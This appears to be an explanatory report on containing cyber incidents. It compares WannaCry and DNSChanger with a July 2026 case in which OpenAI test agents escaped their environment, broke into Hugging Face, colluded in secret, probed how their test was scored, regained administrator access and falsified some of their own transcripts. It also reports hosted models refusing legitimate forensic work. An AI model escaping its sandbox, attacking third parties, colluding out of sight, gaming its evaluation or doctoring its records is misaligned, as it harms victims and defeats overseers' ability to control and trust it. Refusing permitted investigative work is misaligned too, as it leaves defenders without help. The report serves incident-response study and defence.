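The agencies do urge developers to work with one group of outsiders, independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity companies. The companies have more experience preserving evidence and dealing with victims, while the nonprofits know more about how agents behave and why. Investigating a break-in by an agent requires both kinds of knowledge, and either kind of investigator is less independent if the developer decides what they may see.

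Voluntary guidance also does not address government powers. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, argued that the federal government needs stronger capacity to contain significant AI incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a more detailed proposal. Developers of the most advanced models would have to explain, before release, why each system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment and obtain the information it needed to find the cause.

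Such a system would give officials the powers that volunteers lack, and it could also give volunteers' reports more force. A developer may discover an incident through a message from a stranger. If the law counted a credible outside report as discovery, an email from a small wiki's moderator could start the 24-hour countdown.

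## Containing an incident and cleaning up after it

Containing an incident usually means taking away something it depends on, such as a server, a domain name or a password. Outside responders can take away only what they control or can persuade others to give up. Cleaning up is harder because the damage is on machines that belong to thousands or millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the responders.

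### What outsiders can reach

| Means | Who controls it | What an outsider can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Registries and registrars, or anyone if the name is free | Register a free name, or ask for a block | The attacker may have another route, as Conficker's author did |
| Network blocking | Whoever runs the network | Publish lists of hostile addresses | Attackers move, and innocent customers may share the address |
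| Hosting | The company that rents out the server | Send a complaint with evidence | Some hosts ignore complaints |
| Stolen credentials | The account's owner and the service that issued them | Tell both that a password or key is exposed | Cancelling a key can break whatever relies on it |
| Patches | The software's maker, then every owner who has to install them | Find the flaw, help with the fix and tell owners | Many owners never install them |
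| Court orders | Judges, usually at the request of prosecutors or companies | Supply evidence, or run servers for the court | They take time and stop at national borders |

Most hosting companies respond to complaints and police requests, but "bulletproof" hosts attract criminals by refusing to. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* summarises official advice on filtering these hosts' traffic until their customers have to move to companies that do respond.

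Responders often use a quick measure, such as a block, to gain time for a lasting one, such as a patch, because a block works only while somebody maintains it. In both cases below, the quick measure worked very well, but the lasting one was disappointing.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was both a worm and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It entered computers through a hole in the Windows file-sharing service that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. On 12 May 2017 it began infecting machines around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

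Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic who writes online as MalwareTech, was supposed to be on holiday that week. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) is his account of the day. The attack started at about 9 a.m. British time. Hutchins came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to find reports of hospitals being hit all over the country. He got a copy of the worm from a fellow researcher, ran it on an isolated machine and saw it try to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered it and pointed it at a sinkhole.

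He did this to count infections, not to stop them. But the worm's code contained a check that made the domain name an off switch:

1. On reaching a new computer, the worm tried to connect to one long, random-looking domain name.
2. If nothing answered, it encrypted the files and looked for more computers to infect.
3. If something answered, it quit.

Nobody at Kryptos Logic understood this at first. An employee who read the code told Hutchins that registering the name had set off the encryption, which caused some panic. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm again to check, and nothing happened. He then blocked his test machine from reaching the domain, and the worm encrypted the machine's files.

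Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Some test environments answer every request, even for names that do not exist, so a reply from an unregistered domain would suggest that a researcher was watching. Every copy of the worm used the same fixed name, so a single registration affected them all. The people fighting Conficker had needed hundreds of names a day, and later tens of thousands.

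Hutchins found the kill switch domain quickly through ordinary good work, but the effect of registering it was luck. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers routinely register such domains, so someone was bound to register this one. Hutchins had registered several thousand in the previous year. *WannaCry* (2017), published by his employer, Kryptos Logic, also rejects the word "accident".

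By 14 May somebody had produced a version of the worm that ignored the domain, but by a second piece of luck, the part that encrypted files was damaged. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's 2019 study for the security company Sophos, found that this broken version became the most common one. If its encryption had worked, Hutchins's domain would not have stopped it.

The off switch also had to be kept online. Attackers flooded the sinkhole with traffic, and if it had gone down, the original worm would have started encrypting files again. Some network operators may have blocked the domain because they associated it with the attack, unwittingly removing their own protection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped prevent others from mistaking the sinkhole for a criminal's server, and used its data to warn British victims. The FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation helped warn victims elsewhere.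 On 15 May the security company Check Point registered a different off-switch domain for a new version of the worm (Check Point, *WannaCry*, 2017).

Kryptos Logic estimated that the domain averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in about two weeks. The company was assessing its own success, and it counted a computer again each time the worm returned. It estimated that 2 to 3 million affected computers escaped encryption, and thought that WannaCry had disrupted a few hundred thousand others before the switch took effect.

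The registration did not recover anyone's files, remove the worm or close the hole in Windows. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers, involving 12,481 versions of the file. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of them, all of which bypassed the off switch and had damaged encryption. Sophos recorded another 4.3 million attempts in August 2019, all against computers that still lacked a patch released more than two years earlier.

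Sophos saw the original version only 40 times in those three months, but Jamie Hankins, whom Mackenzie credits alongside Hutchins with registering the domain, said the switch had prevented about 60 million "detonations" in June 2019. Both figures can be right, because a copy that reaches the domain quits before it attacks anyone, so Sophos's customers would rarely have encountered it. Many of those detonations presumably came from the same machines restarting. Even so, the domain was still protecting those machines in place of a patch.

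### DNSChanger

DNSChanger had been infecting computers since 2007. It changed which DNS server a computer used. A DNS server translates a website's name into its numerical address, so whoever runs the server can send people to the wrong site. The criminals behind DNSChanger used this to redirect searches and advertising, and made about $14 million.

Police arrested six men in Estonia in November 2011, and the FBI seized the gang's servers in the United States. Switching those servers off would have cut victims off from most of the web, so a court allowed the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a small nonprofit that makes DNS software, to run legitimate replacements at the same addresses. ISC's founder, Paul Vixie, wrote on CircleID that he spent the night of the raid working in New York with a phone headset on and half a dozen chat windows open. Moving the first group of victims to the new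 servers took a couple of hours, and everyone was safe by 7 a.m.

The court order was due to expire in early March 2012. Companies and researchers formed the DNS Changer Working Group to find the victims and help them repair their computers. The replacement servers recorded the internet address of every machine that contacted them, and the group passed these records to internet providers. Hundreds of thousands of victims remained in March, so the court extended the order to 9 July.

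| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | About 4 million | Computers infected since 2007, according to the FBI |
| November 2011 | About 500,000 | Victims who depended on the seized servers, in Vixie's rough estimate |
| 22 May 2012 | 333,908 | Internet addresses that contacted the replacement servers |
| 22 May 2012 | More than 500,000 | Computers still infected, according to Google |
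| 8 July 2012 | About 211,000 | Internet addresses, the day before the shutdown |

The FBI's starting figure comes from CircleID's *Mega International DNS Malware Operation Dismantled, Reports FBI*, and the final count from Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012). The drop from Vixie's estimate to the final count was about 58%. Using the FBI's figure instead suggests that the group cleaned up 95% of the infections, which is far too high because the FBI counted every infection over four years, and many of those computers had probably already been repaired or thrown away. The two May figures differ because all the computers in an office can share one address, as Krebs on Security (2012) explained, so 211,000 addresses probably meant more than 211,000 machines.

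Even the 58% may be too high. In *DNS Changer*, a talk for network operators, Kaeo (2012) noted that some internet providers were already answering their customers' requests themselves. Those customers' computers no longer contacted the replacement servers, so they dropped out of the count even if they were still infected.

Repairs were slow partly because they were difficult. No single tool removed the infection reliably, and many people had to reinstall Windows. The malware had also changed the settings on some home routers, which most owners did not know how to check. Because of the replacement servers, nothing seemed to be wrong. Kaeo said internet providers had not done this kind of work before because there was "no one to force issue".

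General publicity achieved little. Google (2012) attributed this to campaigns that could not target the affected people or were not in their language. Only about half of the victims spoke English as their main language. In late May, Google began showing warnings directly to people whose computers seemed to be infected. The internet company Cloudflare (2012) offered websites a similar warning to show their visitors, and about 12,000 visitors clicked on it for help in the first week. Cloudflare counted all of their computers as cleaned up, but some visitors would have read the instructions and given up.

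Researchers at Georgia Tech later compared how different internet providers had told customers that their computers were infected. According to M3AAWG's *Independent Georgia Tech Study Reveals Best Ways to Tell Customers “You’re Botted”* (2013), phone calls, notices sent with the bill and redirecting customers to a special web page were among the most effective methods. Providers that telephoned their customers may also have given them more help afterwards, so the calls may not explain all of the effect. But the finding makes sense, because people expect to hear from a company that bills them and have learned to ignore strangers who say their computer has a virus.

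Organisations with technical staff cleaned up faster. In early February, the security company Internet Identity found the infection at half of the 500 largest US companies and at 27 of 55 major government bodies. Krebs on Security reported that by 23 February the numbers had fallen to 94 companies and three government bodies.

ISC's servers stopped answering at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 9 July, and the widespread loss of internet access that some newspapers had predicted did not happen. Verizon, which thought it had up to 10,000 infected customers, sent them to a page offering instructions and free technical help. Other providers set up their own substitute servers, according to *DNSChanger Wrap Up* (Sean, 2012), a report for the security company F-Secure.

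Vixie had opposed making such substitutes permanent, but he accepted them if a provider used them to cut off a few customers at a time, so that its help desk could handle the calls. He wrote that society was "much better at strategies for coping than we are at strategies for remediation". The record supports him, since responders protected about half a million victims in one night, but a large share still had the problem eight months later. A deadline probably helped. The number of addresses fell by more than a third in the last seven weeks, although Google's warnings and the providers' substitute servers also contributed. The Conficker group, which never set an end date, was still protecting infected machines more than a decade later.

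### The same means for AI

An AI incident relies on many of the same things as a cyberattack, including servers, network connections and credentials, but it also relies on a model. Who can stop the incident depends largely on who controls that model and where it is acting.

| | Model served by its developer | Open-weight model already copied | Agent acting on other people's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
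| Who can stop it | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | Whoever runs each copy, or that person's host | The owner of the affected system, or whoever runs the agent |
| How fast | Within minutes, once the company knows | Hours or days for a cooperative host; never for every copy | Minutes for a prepared owner; days if someone has to trace the agent first |
| What a volunteer can do | Send examples with times and account names, and warn likely victims | Report servers to their hosts, publish warning signs and help targets fix holes | Warn the owner, save evidence, report exposed keys and help with repairs |
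| What a volunteer cannot do | Suspend accounts, search the logs, or change or withdraw the model | Shut down a rented server (the host can) or seize a private one (a court can order it) | Disconnect the system (its owner can) or force a company to identify the agent's operator (a court can) |

A developer can stop its model quickly only if it knows something is wrong. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board for months during training, and the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in. A warning from outside could therefore save more time than any improvement in how the model is shut down. The warning should also ask the company to keep its logs, since many services delete them on a schedule.

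Withdrawing a model affects every customer, so developers have reason to prefer narrower measures. They can suspend an account, but its owner may open another or move to a competitor. A filter on the model's inputs, rather like the DNSChanger replacement servers, protects people immediately, but customers who see no symptoms will not press the developer to fix the model itself. A developer that announces a filter could also give a date by which it expects to retrain or replace the model.

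A website that hosts an open-weight model can remove the files, but people who already have copies can keep using them. Attackers already build tools around such models. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes Villager, a hacking tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike that uses a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, to automate an attack from start to finish. The person running the tool still needs a computer and an internet connection. If the computer is a rented server, its host can shut it down after a well-documented complaint. If it is in the attacker's home, only the police can reach it, and volunteers do more good by helping likely targets fix the vulnerabilities the tool looks for.

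A system's owner can shut out someone else's agent without knowing whose it is. DseWiki's operator could have required a login or made the site read-only, which would probably have prevented most of the 13,000 edits that followed in June. An outsider who recognises similar activity can tell the owner what it is and suggest which setting to change.

Owners should save the evidence before they clean up, because deleting first can destroy the only record that connects the agent to its operator. For a small website, this can mean copying the pages, the list of edits and the server logs, which takes a few minutes. If an agent has entered a server, the owner should usually disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off erases whatever was in its memory.

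Volunteers need to take the most care with exposed credentials. Somebody who finds a key on a public page should tell its owner and the service that issued it, but should not test it, because that may be a crime. The service can usually cancel the key in seconds. Hutchins warns in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that organisations often clean an infected computer but leave the stolen passwords active because changing them would interrupt somebody's work. The attacker, human or AI, then gets back in with the same password.

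Blocking an agent's internet address is easy but sometimes unwise. A hobby site such as DseWiki could block all of Microsoft's cloud without much loss, but a hospital that did so might cut off its own suppliers.

### Does security experience carry over to AI?

Some experts think established security practice already covers most AI incidents. Others think AI differs in important ways, because it acts too fast and nobody can patch what a model has learned or recall its copies.

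Hutchins made the first case at length in September 2026, writing that automated attacks are old and that AI models are slow compared with ordinary code. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. Attackers have also been getting faster since before chatbots existed. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The average fell for years, reaching 29 minutes in 2025, when the shortest was 27 seconds.

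His remedy does not require AI. Some alerts, such as one for a program copying stored passwords, are almost never false alarms. A company can set its security software to isolate the computer and lock the account as soon as such an alert appears, and investigate afterwards. It can also keep the passwords where an attacker cannot read them. Most companies instead have people check the alert, discuss it and approve a response, which can take days. Checking alerts faster with AI would not help much if approval still takes 30 minutes.

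Hutchins also argued that AI attacks were "extremely rare", but later evidence has weakened that claim. On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. An agentic offensive framework is a program that uses AI agents to carry out stages of a hack. CISA named five, including ARTEX and HexStrike. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that the agency would not say how many federal bodies were affected, so these attacks may still be a small share of all attacks.

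His other evidence has weak points too. He cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview fully took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although the network had no defenders. The success rate was still rising as testers gave the model more computing power, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his advice but objects that he accepted the breakout times in CrowdStrike's report while dismissing its figure of an 89% rise in attacks by hackers who use AI.

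The advice itself has held up better. CISA wrote that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, and recommended familiar measures such as patching promptly, strengthening logins and dividing up networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, takes a similar view of the agents that organisations run themselves. It recommends fitting their risks into an organisation's existing security model and never giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

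The two sides disagree less about speed than they seem to, since both want containment to start before a committee meets. CISA advised organisations to name people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and staff have tested in advance. Hutchins would let software take some of those steps. Automatic isolation does little harm to an office laptop, which somebody can reconnect ten minutes later, but it could be dangerous for a computer that controls a pump or a ventilator. Those systems need a person with the authority to decide, available at any hour.

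There is no patch for a badly behaved AI model. A security team can limit what an agent reaches, but the next agent that runs on the same model may behave the same way. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Windows owners, by contrast, could protect their machines from WannaCry by installing a patch, but so many did not that the difference is smaller in practice. The holes that agents use to enter other people's systems can still be patched in the ordinary way.

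Copies of a released open-weight model can't be recalled, but nobody recalled WannaCry either, and Hutchins reports that it still reaches any server left open to the internet. A worm like WannaCry exploits one vulnerability, though, so a single patch makes it harmless. Someone with a capable open-weight model can have it look for another vulnerability when the first is patched. This seems the strongest argument that AI is different, and it will get stronger as open-weight models improve.

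The argument is weaker in its more dramatic form, that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported this claim by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres. Tait put the chance of escape at zero, which is too low because data centres rent machines to strangers and hackers sometimes break into them. But the host can still switch off a copy running in its data centre.

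Established practice therefore covers the systems under attack better than it covers the model behind the attack. For outside responders, the recent advice mostly means doing more before an incident. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act. Thomas also described somebody at a small water utility who gets that warning at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water. A volunteer can't make that decision for the utility, but could help its staff prepare and test a disconnection list beforehand.

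## A full case from AI: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out within days without knowing whose they were. OpenAI, which could have switched them off, took another week to realise they were its own. No coalition like the one against Conficker formed, and volunteers had almost no part in stopping the intrusion. Outsiders played a larger part afterwards, when three researchers from two nonprofits examined what the agents had done and why.

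| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered from logs |
| 11 July | They get into Hugging Face's own systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the attacker unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own network |
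| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The dates for 17, 19 and 20 July come from OpenAI's technical report. Forlini (2026) compiled most of the other July dates in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, while the companies were still releasing details.

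### Shutting the agents out

The agents reached Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday. The company uses an AI model to sort its security alerts, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system connected the alerts that revealed the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later timeline by the IT company noze, reports that several security tools raised alerts but did not rank them as urgent enough, so nobody had the whole picture during the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The company probably noticed something over the weekend and understood only later how serious it was. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on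 any day of the week, which fits this reading.

On Monday, 13 July, the security team cut the agents' network access. The company closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials they had taken. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. According to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests they were taking. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

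Hugging Face also contacted the authorities. Its disclosure mentions only "law enforcement agencies", but Reuters identified the FBI as one of them. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, who could not establish when Hugging Face had made contact.

### Forensics with an open-weight model

Hugging Face could not be sure which credentials to replace until it knew what the agents had done, and its logs held more than 17,000 of their actions. At one minute per action, reviewing them would have taken one person about seven weeks of full-time work. The company used AI models instead, starting with Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini reports that these two models refused a large part of the work. The team was sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

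The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, where no outside company's filter applied. The work took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had scrambled much of their traffic, including the secrets they had stolen. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets that the team found after reproducing the agents' key. If the team had stopped at the plain search, it would have missed most of the stolen secrets that needed replacing.

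Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. Nobody there yet knew who was behind the attack, so if the team had used OpenAI's hosted models, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but added that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. That is fair, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack. Developers' trusted-access programmes are meant to solve this problem, but they help only people who have joined beforehand, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered even with the analysis of researchers the company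 had invited, until it gave them a version of the model without those filters. Unlike these researchers, most volunteers have no contact at the company whom they could ask for help.

An open-weight model is therefore a practical option for responders who have no help from a developer, if they can find the hardware. Hugging Face had plenty of hardware, but one reader of its disclosure asked how smaller groups would manage. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough for forensic work. That is one person's estimate, but Hugging Face used a compressed version of the model, which needs less memory. Several volunteer groups could share a set of four machines.

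They would still need access to the evidence and somebody to check the results. Hugging Face's reconstruction relied heavily on logs it retrieved, while fighting the intrusion, from an outside server the agents had used as a base. A victim with only its own records would have seen much less of what the agents were doing.

### How fast the agents worked, and how long attribution took

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour over just under 108 hours. The hourly rates below are calculated from noze's daily counts.

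| Date | Recorded actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 |

On the busiest day the agents took an action about every 11 seconds. Hugging Face said they were inside its infrastructure for "roughly two and a half days", in a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Some 4,900 of the actions came before 11 July, so dividing the total by those 60 hours, which gives about 290 actions an hour, overstates the rate. Most of the actions failed, but the pace was dangerous because the agents lost almost nothing by failing and could try something else seconds later.

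The companies worked out who was responsible on 20 July, eleven days after the first recorded action and about a week after the last. At their average pace, the agents could have taken another 27,000 actions in that week. Hugging Face had locked them out by then, but they went on attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked servers. Finding out earlier whose agents they were would still have helped to contain them, even after Hugging Face was safe.

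The discovery was partly luck. While investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

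Each company had part of the information needed to make the connection. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described the attacker's methods in general terms but listed no server names or accounts that another company could look for in its logs. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. If the two had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier, before the agents took over the cluster. Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then, or may have withheld details to protect the police investigation. But it could have asked a coordinator such as CERT/CC to pass the details privately to the main AI developers, without publishing anything.

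### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI and Reuters gave different impressions of who discovered the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

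OpenAI's technical report in August largely supports Reuters' account. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the agents, but it concerned their activity in OpenAI's own network. The July statement was therefore accurate about the alert, but it could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had caught the break-in at Hugging Face.

The date of the companies' first contact is also disputed. OpenAI gives 17 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters the companies first communicated on 20 July. Both dates may be right, since Wolf may not have known about a customer's enquiry or may not have counted it.

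OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test that later led to the intrusion. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, fixed what they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Two days later the agents took the first action that Hugging Face recorded.

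OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July problem did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. These signals were near misses or control incidents in the October guidance's terms, and if a rule had sent every such event to one senior person, that person might have connected them.

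Outsiders could not have seen OpenAI's internal failures. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about them only because the agents attacked another company. Outsiders did find the agents' posts on DseWiki, but those pages would not have shown that staff had looked at an alert in June and let the test continue.

### Stopping the agents and telling other victims

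Once OpenAI knew, its staff acted quickly on the most urgent problems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The same day they blocked the hacking test from running.

Finding every copy of the model took longer, since a research model may be in use in many experiments at once. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but it discovered another copy and shut that down on 29 July. This was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI controlled all the machines involved.

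The agents also used accounts on four other services during the intrusion. They used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI disclosed this on 28 July without naming the services, and said it would continue to notify their owners directly. It also mentioned a few accounts that agents had accessed in other tests.

Reuters named one of the companies, Modal, which runs other people's code on its servers. The agents had taken over an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone on the internet, but Modal's own platform was intact. Hugging Face updated its account of the intrusion on 29 July to make this clear. If the platform itself had been breached, Modal's other customers would have had reason to replace their credentials too.

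OpenAI also reported the security holes its agents had found to JFrog, whose software they had exploited to get out of the test environment. The warning could protect JFrog's other customers, whose systems the agents had never accessed.

Some of the credentials the agents used were already public. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Searching public pages for exposed keys requires no special access, so volunteers could have found these first and warned the owners. A warning might not have stopped the intrusion, because the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, but it would have closed one of their routes.

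### Three researchers and six days

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

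The researchers and OpenAI agreed on a list of seven questions. METR had proposed versions of six of them in an earlier article, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

| Within the inquiry's scope | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and how OpenAI was using them | Whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern |
| What instructions the agents had | How training produced the behaviour |
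| What they did, in what order, and how they reasoned | Whether they would have done worse in other circumstances |
| Whether they hid their actions or worked together | How well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked |
| Whether the test contributed | The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data, but they could not search the company's systems or run the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers. Withdrawing the model was a sensible way to contain it, but this ruled out experiments that might have explained the behaviour. A developer could contain a model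 and still allow such experiments by keeping one sealed copy for supervised tests.

The inquiry suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas in July both companies had described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions. METR found that the agents had learned to produce the answers within hours but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each one. This affects who needs a warning, because removing the answers from a website would not protect it from agents looking for clues about the scoring.

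METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The most troubling finding for future investigators is that the agents tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent succeeded in making it look as though it had run a different command. The cases that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Even so, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with the victim's logs, which the agent has had less opportunity to alter.

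### How independent was it?

Critics in the AI safety community objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, because OpenAI could remove material from the report and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill.

The terms partly support them. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company limited the published version to 30, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. They said that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

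METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

The analysis had technical weaknesses too. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a smaller part in the intrusion. The researchers found that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, one of them did not make clear that an attacker's deceptive code change was malicious. Checking a sample with another company's model would have reduced the risk of shared blind spots.

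There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not hide much within the agreed scope. The researchers chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From the results, they concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, this check would probably have shown it.

The return visits improved the report considerably. The researchers started with about 285 selected transcripts and received a much broader set only on the third visit. Until then, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and they would have published that if the inquiry had lasted only two days. PHASEONE was actually the name of an agent directing hundreds of others.

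The critics' objections to the inquiry's scope are therefore more persuasive than their objections to its findings. METR's account of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July seems reliable, and it corrected OpenAI's early explanation. But the inquiry cannot support any conclusion about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its staff should have stopped the test in June. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's 37-page report covers the periods before and after the attack, while METR and Redwood's 91 pages concentrate on the attack itself. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. For those other periods, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI and on CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

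One important event outside the inquiry's scope occurred on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. OpenAI pointed out that it had trained the two differently in the later stages, where much of a model's behaviour takes shape. An outside team could have tested how much this changed the models' behaviour.

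### What METR wants next time

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", but its own proposals go further. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them. The main questions would be what motivated the agents and how their training and circumstances produced those motives.

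The researchers had access to transcripts and staff, only two of the four kinds of access that METR thinks investigators need. They could describe what the agents did, but were much less likely to find out where the behaviour came from.

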